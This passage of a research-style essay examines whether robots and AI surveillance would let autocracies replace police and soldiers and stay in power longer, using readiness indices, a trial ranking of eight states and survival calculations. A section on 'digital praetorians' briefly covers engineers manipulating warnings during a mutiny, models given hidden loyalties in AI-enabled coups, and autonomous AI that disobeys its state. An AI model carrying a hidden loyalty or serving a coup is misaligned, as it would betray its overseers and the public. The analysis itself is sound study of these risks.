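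Reuters reported in 2021 that Mali's military government was negotiating to pay Wagner about $10.8 million a month for perhaps 1,000 men. That comes to about $130,000 per man per year, or $130 million in total, slightly more than Uganda's whole camera contract. Part of the price is for experience fighting jihadists, which Mali's rulers needed more than protection from protesters. Still, a government willing to pay that much for a foreign soldier would probably pay well for a machine that could do his job.

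Foreign fighters are often willing to use as much force as a ruler wants. The UN human rights office concluded that Malian troops and foreign military personnel killed at least 500 people in the village of Moura in March 2022. But foreign fighters win less reliably. Wagner sent about 200 men to fight insurgents in northern Mozambique in 2019 and withdrew them within months after losses. The government then turned to a South African company and later to Rwandan troops. In July 2024, Tuareg rebels and jihadists killed dozens of Wagner men in northern Mali.

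A supplier can recall people as well as switch off software. In August 2024 about 100 Russian fighters left Burkina Faso to defend Russia's Kursk region from a Ukrainian invasion. Burkina Faso's military ruler, Ibrahim Traoré, had taken power in a coup two years earlier and had reason to fear another. He kept his Turkish drones, but drones cannot replace bodyguards.

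## How can readiness be measured, and does the ranking depend on the method?

Readiness is how far a state has the industry, money, data, permission and motive to replace its police and soldiers with machines. No published index seems to distinguish this from merely owning surveillance equipment or weapons. Uganda has thousands of police cameras and Burkina Faso flies armed drones, but neither is close to replacing its police or soldiers. Existing indices measure surveillance, censorship, factory robots, police numbers or the rule of law, and each covers at most one part of readiness. The ranking also depends on how these measures are combined. In a trial with eight states, China came first when the scores were added up, but joint last when only each state's lowest score counted.

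### Indices of surveillance and censorship

The best-known early attempt is the AI Global Surveillance Index (Carnegie Endowment, 2019). Steven Feldstein, a political scientist, compiled it from open sources on 176 countries and found that at least 75 used AI for surveillance, including 51% of advanced demococracies but only 37% of closed autocracies. Military spending predicted adoption better than type of government did, and 40 of the 50 biggest military spenders had such systems.

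The index records only whether a technology is present, so a country with one modest city system counts the same as China. Feldstein chose this approach because he thought too little was known to score the extent of use without bias. *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, by the video surveillance trade publication IPVM, found that the index both overcounted and undercounted. Some of the index's sources described cameras without AI, including models from 2009, while the Chinese company Hikvision was selling AI cameras in almost every country, far more than the 75 the index counted. Feldstein removed several sources, but replied that he was interested in governments using AI at scale, which a few cameras on sale would not show.

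Feldstein's later *Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (2026) combines eight ratings of internet filtering, shutdowns, censorship, social media monitoring, disinformation and arrests for political content. Only the arrests involve physical force, and more arrests would suggest more police work, not less. The ratings come from country experts, usually at least five for each question. The *Digital Society Survey Codebook* (Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues, 2026) strongly advises against using estimates based on three or fewer experts. Mostly small countries have this problem.

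The September 2026 Carnegie collection introduced by Feldstein and Joshi reports that the average score rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. The number of countries above the average rose from 86 to 91. Scores increased in the United States and Italy as well as in China and Russia. These figures suggest that online repression is spreading, but they do not cover machines that patrol or use force.

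Other AI indices measure something other than readiness to automate internal security. Oxford Insights' *2019 Government AI Readiness Index* (2019) scored 194 governments on how well placed they were to use AI in public services. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) has an indicator for misuse by the state, such as mass surveillance and social scoring, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* rates national AI policies on 12 metrics. The last two assess how governments regulate and use AI, so a government could score badly on either without having any police robots.

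The closest existing measure is a pilot index by Snell, Mohamed and colleagues in *AI-Amplified Democratic Backsliding*. It rates 27 countries on their vulnerability to an AI-amplified slide towards authoritarian rule, from Denmark (86.2, the safest) to China (28.6). It combines measures of inequality, the information environment, divisions among elites, state capacity and polarisation. The team leaves AI-aided surveillance and loyalty screening for future work. The choice of method can change the ranking considerably. New Zealand fell from 10th to 19th when the team replaced the ordinary average with a geometric one, which gave more weight to its poor score on polarisation.

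### Robots, police and courts

Robot density is the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*, Singapore had 818 in 2024, the United States 307 and China 166, which put China 22nd in the world. Yet China had about 2 million robots, by far the most of any country. Density measures how automated a country's factories are, but the number of police robots it could build depends more on its total output.

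China's density also shows why data quality matters. The federation put it at 470 for 2023, third in the world, before Chinese statisticians revised their count of workers. *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas* (Demaitre, 2026) quotes the robotics specialist Aaron Prather, who thinks analysts will have to rethink how they see China as a robot power. But the revision did not change the number of robots in China's factories.

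Police counts are worse. GovInsider's *Charted* gives China one officer for every 856 people, or about 117 per 100,000. Pei's estimate of 2 million officers implies about 140, and another circulating figure, 3.6 million, would imply more than 250. The Singapore Ministry of Law's *Handout on Law and Order Statistics* gives Singapore 170 per 100,000 but counts only regular officers, not the conscripts and auxiliaries who work beside them. Its entry for Japan lists a population of 14 million, which is Tokyo's. Our World in Data's *Police officers per 1,000 people* (2023) uses figures that governments reported to the United Nations, covers different countries in different years and ends in 2015.

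Even an accurate ratio of police to population would be hard to interpret. A low ratio could mean that there are few officers to replace, or that the government is short of officers and wants machines. The size of the task depends more on the total number of officers. China and Singapore have similar ratios, but Singapore has about 10,000 regular officers and China has 2 million.

V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026*, from a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, offers the most complete data. Its liberal component index runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far courts, legislatures and civil liberties restrain the executive. China scores 0.14, Russia 0.15 and Saudi Arabia 0.18, but the margins of error are too wide to rank the three. Because the index covers restraints on government in general, Singapore scores slightly higher than the United States, even though Singapore's police face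 few legal obstacles to buying robots. Scores can also change quickly. V-Dem reports that the American score on its broader Liberal Democracy Index fell by 24% in one year, and the country dropped from 20th to 51st place.

### Eight states compared

| State | Factory robots per 10,000 workers | Income per head | Police per 100,000 people | V-Dem liberal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 166 | $13,000 | about 140 | 0.14 |
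| UAE | – | $50,000 | – | 0.26 |
| Saudi Arabia | – | $35,000 | – | 0.18 |
| Russia | – | $15,000 | about 500 | 0.15 |
| Iran | – | $5,000 | about 250 | 0.32 |
| Israel | – | $54,000 | about 290 | 0.85 |
| Singapore | 818 | $91,000 | 170 | 0.77 |
| United States | 307 | $85,000 | about 240 | 0.75 |

The incomes are rounded World Bank figures for 2024, and the police ratios come from various years since 2015. The federation's announcement gives robot densities for only three of the eight states. The table omits the two Feldstein indices because one records only whether the technology is present and the other covers online repression.

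Because of these gaps, any overall score has to rely partly on judgement. The rules below cover the six factors for comparing states, with law scored by how much it permits.

| Factor | Weight | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 0.20 | 1 if the state mass-produces drones and walking robots; 0.75 if it makes both in smaller numbers; 0.5 if it makes many drones but few ground robots; 0.25 if it makes a few models and imports the rest |
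| Money | 0.20 | Income per head divided by $50,000, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Force to be replaced | 0.10 | 1 for under 50,000 police; 0.75 for under 200,000; 0.5 for under 500,000; 0.25 for under a million; 0.1 for more |
| Surveillance | 0.20 | 1 if police can search cameras against national records in most of the country; 0.75 in the main cities; 0.5 in one city or territory, or through separate systems; 0.25 hardly anywhere |
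| Permission | 0.15 | 1 minus the V-Dem liberal component |
| Motive | 0.15 | 1 if the government has reason to fear defection and is short of enforcers; 0.5 for one of these; 0.25 for neither |

If one operator could watch only two posts, a $100,000 patrol robot would break even at a wage close to the $50,000 threshold. Police totals are missing for the UAE and Saudi Arabia, so the ranking uses the size of their armed forces instead. Israel's figure allows for the soldiers who police the West Bank. The industry, surveillance and motive scores are judgements, and another analyst could reasonably move most of them up or down a step.

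| State | Industry | Money | Force | Surveillance | Permission | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| UAE | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Russia | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Iran | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Israel | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
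| Singapore | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| United States | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

### Three ways to combine the scores

A weighted sum multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. In the order of the columns above:

China: 0.200 + 0.052 + 0.010 + 0.200 + 0.129 + 0.075 = 0.67

UAE: 0.050 + 0.200 + 0.075 + 0.150 + 0.111 + 0.038 = 0.62

Israel: 0.100 + 0.200 + 0.075 + 0.100 + 0.023 + 0.075 = 0.57

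A weighted geometric mean raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. A very low score pulls down the product, and a zero would make the product zero, so no rule gives any of these states a zero.

China: 1 × 0.764 × 0.794 × 1 × 0.978 × 0.901 = 0.53

UAE: 0.758 × 1 × 0.972 × 0.944 × 0.956 × 0.812 = 0.54

Israel: 0.871 × 1 × 0.972 × 0.871 × 0.752 × 0.901 = 0.50

The third method uses each state's lowest score, without weights, on the theory that a state's worst bottleneck limits how far it can go. China's lowest score is 0.10, for the size of its police force. The UAE's is 0.25 and Israel's is 0.15.

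| State | Weighted sum | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.67 (1st) | 0.53 (2nd) | 0.10 (joint 7th) |
| UAE | 0.62 (2nd) | 0.54 (1st) | 0.25 (joint 1st) |
| Singapore | 0.61 (3rd) | 0.52 (3rd) | 0.23 (5th) |
| Israel | 0.57 (4th) | 0.50 (6th) | 0.15 (6th) |
| Russia | 0.56 (5th) | 0.51 (4th) | 0.25 (joint 1st) |
| United States | 0.55 (6th) | 0.47 (7th) | 0.25 (joint 1st) |
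| Saudi Arabia | 0.54 (7th) | 0.50 (5th) | 0.25 (joint 1st) |
| Iran | 0.41 (8th) | 0.34 (8th) | 0.10 (joint 7th) |

China and the UAE swap places between the first two methods, but the gap between their geometric means is far too small to be meaningful. If China's force score were 0.25 instead of 0.10, its geometric mean would rise to 0.59 and it would lead again. The lowest-score method is even cruder. It ranks the United States level with Russia because it ignores all their other scores.

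None of the three methods suits every factor. Adding scores works where strength in one factor can make up for weakness in another. The UAE makes few robots, for example, but can buy them from China. But money can't supply a motive, so a low motive score should hold a state back however rich it is. One compromise is to use the higher of the industry and money scores as a single score for supply, and to leave out the size of the force because a country with China's factories could equip a large one. Each state's readiness is then the lowest of its remaining scores. By this method, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia share first place with 0.50, while the UAE drops to 0.25 because its rulers have little to fear from their enforcers.

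The weights are also guesses. A statistician would normally estimate them from past cases, but no state has yet replaced its enforcers with machines.

### Which results hold up

The choice of data can matter as much as the formula. If the industry score were robot density divided by Singapore's 818, China's weighted sum would fall from 0.67 to 0.51 and Singapore's would rise from 0.61 to 0.76, even though Singapore buys many of its robots from China.

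Israel's rank depends on whether it is scored on people's rights in Israel or in the West Bank. V-Dem rates the West Bank separately, at 0.31, and using that figure raises Israel's permission score from 0.15 to 0.69. Israel would then score 0.65 on the weighted sum, just behind China, and rank first on both other methods. The West Bank rating probably also reflects how the Palestinian Authority governs, so it is an imperfect measure of the restraints on Israel's army. But for the places where the army has installed remote-controlled guns, it is a better guide than Israel's own rating.

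Iran ranks last or joint last on all three methods, which looks like the firmest result. But it has automated penalties further than most of these states, by sending drivers text messages and cutting off phones. It also had the largest decline in internet freedom among the 38 countries that Freedom House assessed for the year to May 2026. The trial index does not capture this. A separate index for penalties would give more weight to vehicle and phone records and much less to industry.

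### Where the errors come from

Counting announcements can overstate what police have deployed. Such a count would have credited Dubai with progress toward a police force in which one in four officers is a robot. The Carnegie Endowment warned that companies such as Huawei may want to advertise their capabilities, while others keep their documents out of the public domain. A stricter count would include a machine only after someone other than the seller or the police had seen it in regular use.

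Secrecy causes the opposite error. Feldstein found hints of AI surveillance in Belarus and Turkmenistan, among other countries, but not enough evidence to include them. As Bernard notes, Sania and colleagues chose their six systems partly because enough reliable information was available. Such methods favour states with procurement notices, a free press and leaks. The American immigration agency's robot dogs are easy to count because the agency had to publish its order. A Chinese paramilitary unit could be testing armed robots on a closed base without any outsider knowing. A lack of evidence should therefore widen the range of a state's possible scores instead of lowering its score.

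Counting surveillance as enforcement inflates the scores of states with many cameras. In the trial index, surveillance contributes 0.20 of China's 0.67, although officers still make the arrests. A separate score for machines that can stop or restrain someone would be near zero for every state on the list except Israel, whose remote-controlled guns can stop people by shooting them. If this score were added under the geometric or lowest-score method, almost every state's overall score would be close to zero, which is probably the most accurate description of readiness today.

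The scores count wealth several times, because rich states score well on money and the same wealth pays for their cameras and factory robots. Removing the money factor and scaling up the other weights moves Russia from fifth to second on the weighted sum, with a score of 0.63, and puts Iran ahead of Israel and the United States. Income per head is also a poor measure of what a government can spend. Total national income would put the United States and China far ahead of the UAE, but would not show that many Chinese local governments are short of money.

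### What should move a score

| Factor | Raises the score | Lowers the score |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | A robot restrains a struggling person without an officer's help; home-made chips replace imported ones | A supplier cuts off parts, software or computing |
| Money | The budget covers years of maintenance as well as purchases | Broken machines stay broken |
| Force to be replaced | One operator safely supervises more machines | Each machine still needs an officer beside it |
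| Surveillance | Police link separate databases and act on the matches | Officials block data sharing, or false alarms lead to a rollback |
| Permission | A law lets machines use force without a human command | A court or legislature bans such use and the police comply |
| Motive | A unit refuses orders, or vacancies keep growing despite higher pay | Veterans or foreign recruits fill the posts |

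Some of these observations affect more than one factor. A mutiny strengthens a ruler's motive, but it can also deprive him of the technicians and commanders he would need to run the machines. New contracts should change the score only slightly until the machines are working. The strongest evidence would still be a shrinking police force that did as much as before, provided that soldiers, auxiliaries and private guards had not taken over the work.

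## Would automated enforcement keep an autocracy in power longer?

Automated enforcement would probably keep an autocracy in power longer. Obedient machines would protect a ruler best against uprisings, which have brought down relatively few dictators. Between 1946 and 2008, uprisings removed about a tenth of the autocrats who lost power by unconstitutional means, while their own colleagues removed two-thirds. Machines could also protect a ruler against his colleagues, provided he kept control of the machines. They would help much less with his old age or a failing economy.

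### How rulers and regimes fall

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik traced how 303 authoritarian leaders lost office between 1946 and 2008, excluding natural deaths and constitutional exits such as elections.

| Cause of the leader's fall | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
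| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik calls every removal by insiders a coup, whether or not soldiers took part. His count therefore includes Nikita Khrushchev's removal by his Soviet colleagues in 1964.

A leader's fall often leaves the regime in place. When extremists assassinated Egypt's president Anwar Sadat in 1981, Hosni Mubarak took over from the same inner circle. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) counts this as a change of leader within the same regime, because the rules about who could rule had not changed. Geddes and her colleagues dated 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 and found that only about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime. More than half of the regimes that ended gave way to another autocracy. The median regime lasted 14 years, but the yearly risk of failure ranged from about 2% for monarchies to 13% for military regimes.

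Revolts have become a more common way for autocrats to lose power. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2014), in *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt*, extended Svolik's data to 2012. Revolts accounted for 4% of all exits during the Cold War, 12% afterwards and a quarter between 2010 and 2012. Military coups fell from about half of exits in the 1960s and 1970s to under 10% in the last decade of the data, probably in part because there are fewer military regimes. *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz) reports that such regimes made up 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 but less than 10% by the mid-2010s.

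This trend may not last. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) covers more than 1,900 regimes since 1789, including democracies, and finds that coups and uprisings have both come in waves. Uprisings peaked around 1848 and again in the 1920s. Since 2020, a run of coups in Africa has interrupted the decline in coups.

### What defection does to a government

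The best-known evidence on defection comes from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), which compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. The study counted a defection only if the security forces' obedience broke down on a large scale.

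In 94 nonviolent campaigns, the odds of full success rather than failure were about 46 times higher when soldiers defected. The sample is too small for the exact figure to be reliable, but the association is large. In violent campaigns, there was no clear link between defection and success. Stephan and Chenoweth caution that their data cannot show whether defection caused success, because the data do not record the order of events. Some soldiers may have changed sides because the ruler was already losing.

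Mass defections occurred in only about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns. The others won without them, so machines that always followed orders might not have saved those governments. But some of those rulers may have given up early because they feared their soldiers would refuse orders, and machines would have removed that fear.

A government can lose a territory even when its soldiers obey, as Indonesia did in East Timor. In November 1991 Indonesian troops fired on a funeral procession in Dili, the capital of the occupied territory, and killed more than 200 people. A British filmmaker recorded it, and the footage caused outrage around the world. Indonesia's ruler, Suharto, fell in 1998 after protests at home. Under heavy foreign pressure, his successor allowed a referendum in 1999, and nearly 80% of East Timorese voters chose independence. If machines had fired on the procession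 instead, the film would have done Indonesia the same damage.

Governments have become better at surviving protest even without automated enforcement. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extends the count to 628 campaigns up to 2019. The success rate of nonviolent campaigns reached 65% in the 1990s but was below 34% after 2010. Chenoweth attributes the decline partly to smarter repression but more to changes in the movements. Average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010, and organisers came to rely more on street demonstrations than on strikes. Automated enforcement would help a ruler most against demonstrations, because machines can clear a square but cannot make people go to work.

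### Egypt and Bahrain in 2011

Mass protests began in Egypt on 25 January 2011. Three days later crowds overwhelmed the police, who withdrew from much of Cairo, and the army moved in. On 31 January the army announced that it would not use force against the protesters. Accounts differ on whether President Mubarak ever ordered it to fire. He resigned on 11 February, and a council of generals took power.

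Egypt's generals had their own reasons to let Mubarak go. Many did not want his son Gamal, a businessman, to succeed him. Egypt also depended on foreign aid, and Chenoweth notes that its army paid close attention to scrutiny from democracies such as the United States.

In Bahrain, the protests started on 14 February and drew a far larger share of the population. By some estimates, more than 100,000 people marched on a single day, in a country with fewer than 600,000 citizens. But Bahrain's forces, many of them recruited abroad, obeyed orders. In mid-March, about 1,500 Saudi and Emirati troops and police arrived to support them. Bahraini forces cleared the protesters' camp for good, and the Al Khalifa family still rules the country.

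The enforcers' choices fit the two outcomes better than crowd size does. But they do not explain everything, because Mubarak also had no neighbour willing to send troops.

Machines would probably have changed little in Bahrain, where the security forces obeyed orders. In Egypt, riot-control machines under the Interior Ministry might have held central Cairo on 28 January 2011, in which case Mubarak would not have needed the army. If the army had owned the machines, the generals could have kept them in barracks. Mubarak would have needed a force that answered only to him, and his generals would have had good reason to prevent that.

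Egypt also doesn't fit neatly into one category in Svolik's table. Protesters made Mubarak's position untenable, but his own officers forced him out. Preventing the uprising might have prevented the coup as well.

### A survival calculation

Suppose that an autocracy has a 5% chance of breaking down each year. Insiders account for 3 percentage points of this risk, uprisings for 1 and everything else for 1. If the risk stays constant, the chance of surviving t years is 0.95 to the power of t. The median survival time is the point at which this chance falls to one half:

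t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 = 13.5 years

This is close to the 14-year median that Geddes and colleagues found. If machines ended the risk of an uprising, the yearly risk would drop to 4% and the median would rise to 17 years. If they also halved the risk from insiders, the yearly risk would be 2.5% and the median would be 27 years. The chance of lasting 30 years would rise from 21% to 29% in the first case and to 47% in the second.

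Real shares change these results considerably. The table keeps the total risk at 5% a year and divides it in three ways.

| Yearly risk, in percentage points | Median without machines | No uprisings | No uprisings and half the insider risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example: insiders 3, uprisings 1, other 1 | 13.5 years | 17.0 years | 27.4 years |
| Svolik's shares, 1946–2008: insiders 3.38, uprisings 0.53, other 1.09 | 13.5 years | 15.2 years | 24.6 years |
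| Shares close to those of the early 2010s: insiders 0.5, uprisings 1.25, other 3.25 | 13.5 years | 18.1 years | 19.5 years |

On the older figures, ending uprisings adds less than two years in power, and most of the benefit comes from controlling insiders. On the recent figures, ending uprisings adds nearly five years, and controlling insiders adds little more. The recent figures probably understate the importance of insiders because they count only military coups. Their "other" category also includes natural deaths and elections, many of which leave the regime in power. Both sets of shares are for leaders rather than regimes because Geddes and colleagues do not give a comparable breakdown for all regimes.

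Nobody has evidence that machines would halve the insider risk. The Chinese research on monitoring was about neighbourhood staff, who could not stage a coup. The calculation also treats the risks as separate, although Egypt shows that they are linked.

Counting fallen leaders may also understate how much rulers fear mass revolt, because the count omits revolts that rulers headed off with concessions. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that leaders liberalise when the masses are the greater threat and tighten their rule when insiders are. If machines removed the threat of revolt, rulers would have less reason to make concessions, and autocracy could last longer than the calculation suggests.

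### Digital praetorians

Gunitsky and Schneier object that a ruler who automates his state comes to depend on the few engineers who run it. They call the engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who at first protected the emperors but by the second century were auctioning the empire. The engineers' work is too technical for the ruler to check. They decide which threats he hears about, and they can adjust the software that selects whom to arrest. During a mutiny like Wagner's, they could make a deal with the challenger and delay the warnings by a few hours.

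In the example above, even a small risk of this kind could cancel the benefit of automation. If machines removed the 1-point risk of an uprising but the engineers added 1 point to the insider risk, the total would still be 5%.

A ruler already depends on intelligence chiefs who can mislead him, so depending on engineers would not be an entirely new kind of risk. He can pay fifty engineers better and watch them more closely than he could fifty thousand soldiers. He could also set up rival teams to inspect each other's code, much as rulers have long set up rival guard units. Engineers who switched off the machines would still need someone with a following to take over the government. On the other hand, a small group can keep a secret more easily. A general planning a coup has to sound out other officers, any of whom may report him, while three engineers may need to talk only to one another.

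AI could also replace the engineers. Gunitsky doubts that AI systems will run themselves in the foreseeable future, but in the summer of 2026 he spoke to a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that they soon would. If the researcher is right, the ruler will depend on the digital praetorians only for a while, and then on the AI itself and whoever trained it. In their study of AI-enabled coups, Davidson and colleagues warn that a developer could give a model a hidden loyalty, which would pass to every machine the model controlled. The ruler could use another supplier's AI to check for hidden loyalties, but would then have to trust that supplier.

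More capable AI therefore strengthens the ruler's position only if he can verify whom it obeys. Otherwise he risks betrayal by a single company or program instead of by several people.

### Hacking, outages and flattery

Hackers could turn a ruler's machines against him or stop them. In August 2021, hackers published security camera footage from Evin prison in Tehran that showed guards beating prisoners. Armed machines would attract more determined attackers, including foreign governments. A human force usually falls apart unit by unit, which may give its commander time to respond, but a single flaw could simultaneously stop every machine that runs the same software.

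An outage could also disable the machines, even without an attack. Iran and Uganda both cut internet access when they most feared unrest. A ruler who relied on remote-controlled machines could do the same only if the machines had their own network. Hamas attacked such a network at the Gaza fence by dropping explosives from drones onto its communications towers. Autonomous machines could keep working without a connection, but nobody could call them back if they fired on the wrong crowd.

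A ruler could reduce these dangers by buying several different systems and keeping some human troops in reserve. But several systems would cost more than one, and the troops could still refuse orders.

Advanced AI might also disobey without any human plotter. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues that even the strictest authoritarian state cannot hold autonomous AI to account, just as it cannot stop pollution from blowing across its borders. His argument is legal and conceptual, and it concerns AI agents that can control money and computing power for themselves. A robot that follows fixed rules at a gate is much less likely to disobey. A ruler could therefore choose simpler machines, but would need more people to operate them.

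Another objection is that automation would leave rulers badly informed. "Spirals of Delusion", a *Foreign Affairs* article by Henry Farrell and two other scholars, argues that AI can undermine autocracies by reinforcing their ideologies and fantasies (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline of Western Civilization Optimized*). Dictators misjudge the public without AI too. In December 1989 Romania's Nicolae Ceauşescu called a rally in Bucharest to condemn riots in other parts of the country. The crowd of about 100,000 turned on him, protests spread, and the army stopped using force against civilians. He was arrested within three days, then executed after a summary trial.

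AI could give a ruler better information than officials who distort their reports to protect their careers, but those officials would still choose what the system measures and what the ruler sees. Repression also makes the data less reliable. Yang, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), tested AI on Chinese censorship data and found that it became less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression. The drop was larger in crises, as his argument about self-censorship predicts, and more data did not easily fix it. Lian's calibration dilemma, between false alarms and missed threats, would therefore be hardest to manage in a crisis, when the ruler most needs accurate information. These problems affect finding opponents more than stopping them, so a ruler with enough obedient machines could survive a surprise like the one that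 brought down Ceauşescu.

### Four threats, four different effects

Machines would reduce the threat of uprisings more than any other threat. Surveillance already discourages some uprisings. According to CNAS (2020), a US think tank, people change their behaviour when they assume that software is watching them, before the police have to use force. Machines that could clear a street would also close Lian's last-mile gap between finding opponents and stopping them. Opponents will also have AI. In Truex's interview, Molly Roberts expects it to help both organisers and governments, as social media did.

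Automation could make coup attempts rarer but successful ones more complete. Maria Nagawa argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that leaders can now identify and punish, on a large scale, officials they consider disloyal. They could do the same to officers. A plotter in a human army has to win over unit after unit, and some may resist. But if a machine army had a single command centre, a plotter who seized it might control the whole force within minutes.

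Svolik calls rulers "established autocrats" once they have taken so much power that their allies can no longer credibly threaten to remove them. Few rulers reach that position, because their allies usually have the means to stop them first. Machines that obeyed only the ruler could help more of them reach it. Established autocrats mostly lose power for reasons unrelated to their inner circle. Stalin died after a stroke, a foreign army toppled Saddam Hussein, and an uprising brought down Muammar Gaddafi. If machines could put down uprisings, the main threats to such a ruler would be invasion and his own death.

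The death of an autocrat who personally controlled automated enforcement might well end his regime. In what Geddes and colleagues call personalist dictatorships, where one man controls policy and appointments, the regime tends to end when the leader falls. The median military or personalist regime lasted only eight years. Machines controlled by one person would push a state towards this type, lengthening his rule but making an orderly succession harder. He would have to arrange for someone to inherit control of them, and an heir who already had the codes might use them to seize power early. A ruling party could handle this better by attaching control to an office, as China does by giving command of its armed forces to the chairman of its Central Military Commission.

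Personalist rulers also have the most to lose by leaving. After losing power, 69% of them faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37% of leaders in dominant-party regimes. Personalist rulers therefore have the strongest reason to buy machines that keep them in power, whatever happens to the regime afterwards.

Automated enforcement would protect a ruler least against economic failure. Djuve and colleagues find that low income and slow or negative growth both predict regime breakdown, and that low income is strongly linked to breakdown through uprisings. Machines could help a ruler survive the riots that follow a crash, but they could not restore people's incomes or his tax revenue. Strikes would still hurt him too. In South Africa, white business owners began to support the movement against apartheid after strikes by Black workers, boycotts and foreign sanctions.

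Strikes will matter less if AI takes over much of the work. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* expects AI to replace human labour and concentrate wealth in fewer hands, which would make a ruler less dependent on workers as well as on soldiers. The ruler of an oil-exporting state is already partly in this position. Until AI replaces that labour, a ruler in an economic crisis would have to pay to maintain his machines just as his revenue fell. Uganda failed to maintain its police cameras even without such a crisis.

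## Would the first adopters make other autocracies harder to overthrow?

A state that automated its internal security could help other autocracies resist overthrow. They could imitate it, buy machines and training from it, or call on it during an uprising. They might also face less foreign pressure if repression became less visible. Its closest partners would probably benefit most. But a ruler who relied on another state's machines would give that state leverage over him. Surveillance equipment alone has also not ended uprisings. Bangladesh's government spent heavily on it but fell to protests in 2024.

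### Autocracies with friends last longer

Tansey, Koehler and Schmotz (2017), in *Ties to the Rest*, tested whether ties between autocracies help them survive, using data on 250 regimes from 1949 to 2008. In their model, an increase of one standard deviation in trade with other autocracies lowers the risk of breakdown by 86%. The same increase lowers the risk by 39% for diplomatic missions, 24% for migration and 17% for geographic closeness.

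The trade result is too large to take literally. It would cut a 5% yearly risk of breakdown to 0.7% and raise median survival from 13.5 years to about a century. Regimes that last also have more time to build up trade, so survival may cause some of the ties. To check for this, Tansey and colleagues used older measurements of each tie, and the diplomatic effect faded after one year and the trade effect after four. The results for migration and distance held up better, and survival can't change how far a regime is from its neighbours.

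Ties to Russia and China in particular gave no such protection, and trade with them was associated with a higher risk of breakdown. But the data end in 2008, before China exported many surveillance systems.

### Copying and buying

Autocrats already learn from one another. Tansey and colleagues cite Singapore, which showed its neighbours that a government could develop the internet without giving up political control. Penalties like Iran's text messages would be easy to copy. Outsiders would find it harder to judge whether a robot force works. A visiting minister can watch robots patrol, but he can't tell whether they have prevented an uprising, and his hosts have every reason to say they have. Purchases may therefore spread faster than any real ability to stop a crowd.

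Carrozza and colleagues think that sales of surveillance systems matter most in countries that are only partly authoritarian. China spent decades building up neighbourhood committees and local police stations. Governments that never did so can now buy cameras and software as a package, but the package doesn't include staff, so a buyer may learn where its opponents are and have nobody to send after them. Machines that could use force would fill that gap, and would help a weak state more than they would help China.

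Armed machines supplied by a first adopter might not protect the buyer from his own generals. *The Durability of Client Regimes* (2020) examines autocracies that great powers sponsored between 1946 and 2010. It finds that Soviet sponsorship reduced the risk of collapse, while American, French and British sponsorship made no clear difference. The study attributes this to the Soviet Union imposing effective measures against coups on its clients, which the Western powers did not do. A supplier of armed machines could do something similar by controlling which commanders could use them. If it simply delivered them to the army, officers might use them in a coup.

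### Two rescues by human forces

Foreign troops helped to save the rulers of Bahrain in 2011 and Kazakhstan in 2022. In both cases the foreigners mostly guarded buildings.

| | Bahrain, March 2011 | Kazakhstan, January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign force | About 5,000, from Saudi Arabia and other Gulf monarchies | 2,000 to 2,500, mostly Russian |
| Speed | First troops arrived on the day of the king's request | First troops arrived within about a day of the request |
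| Task | Guard vital sites and prepare for a foreign attack | Guard the airport, government buildings and other sites |
| Who confronted the protesters | Bahraini forces | Kazakh forces |
| Result | Protest camp cleared two days later; the dynasty still rules | Unrest suppressed within days; the president stayed in power |

The figures for Bahrain come from the Bahrain Independent Commission of Inquiry, which the king appointed and which reported in November 2011. Its total includes naval and support personnel and is much higher than the 1,000 troops that PBS reported entering on 14 March. The commission found no evidence that the Gulf force had abused anyone. It investigated one killing that witnesses blamed on a Saudi unit and concluded that Bahraini soldiers were responsible. However, it relied on the Bahraini government's own reports for its account of the force's tasks. Even if the Gulf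 troops never met a protester, they supported the crackdown by moving into bases that Bahraini units had left for the field.

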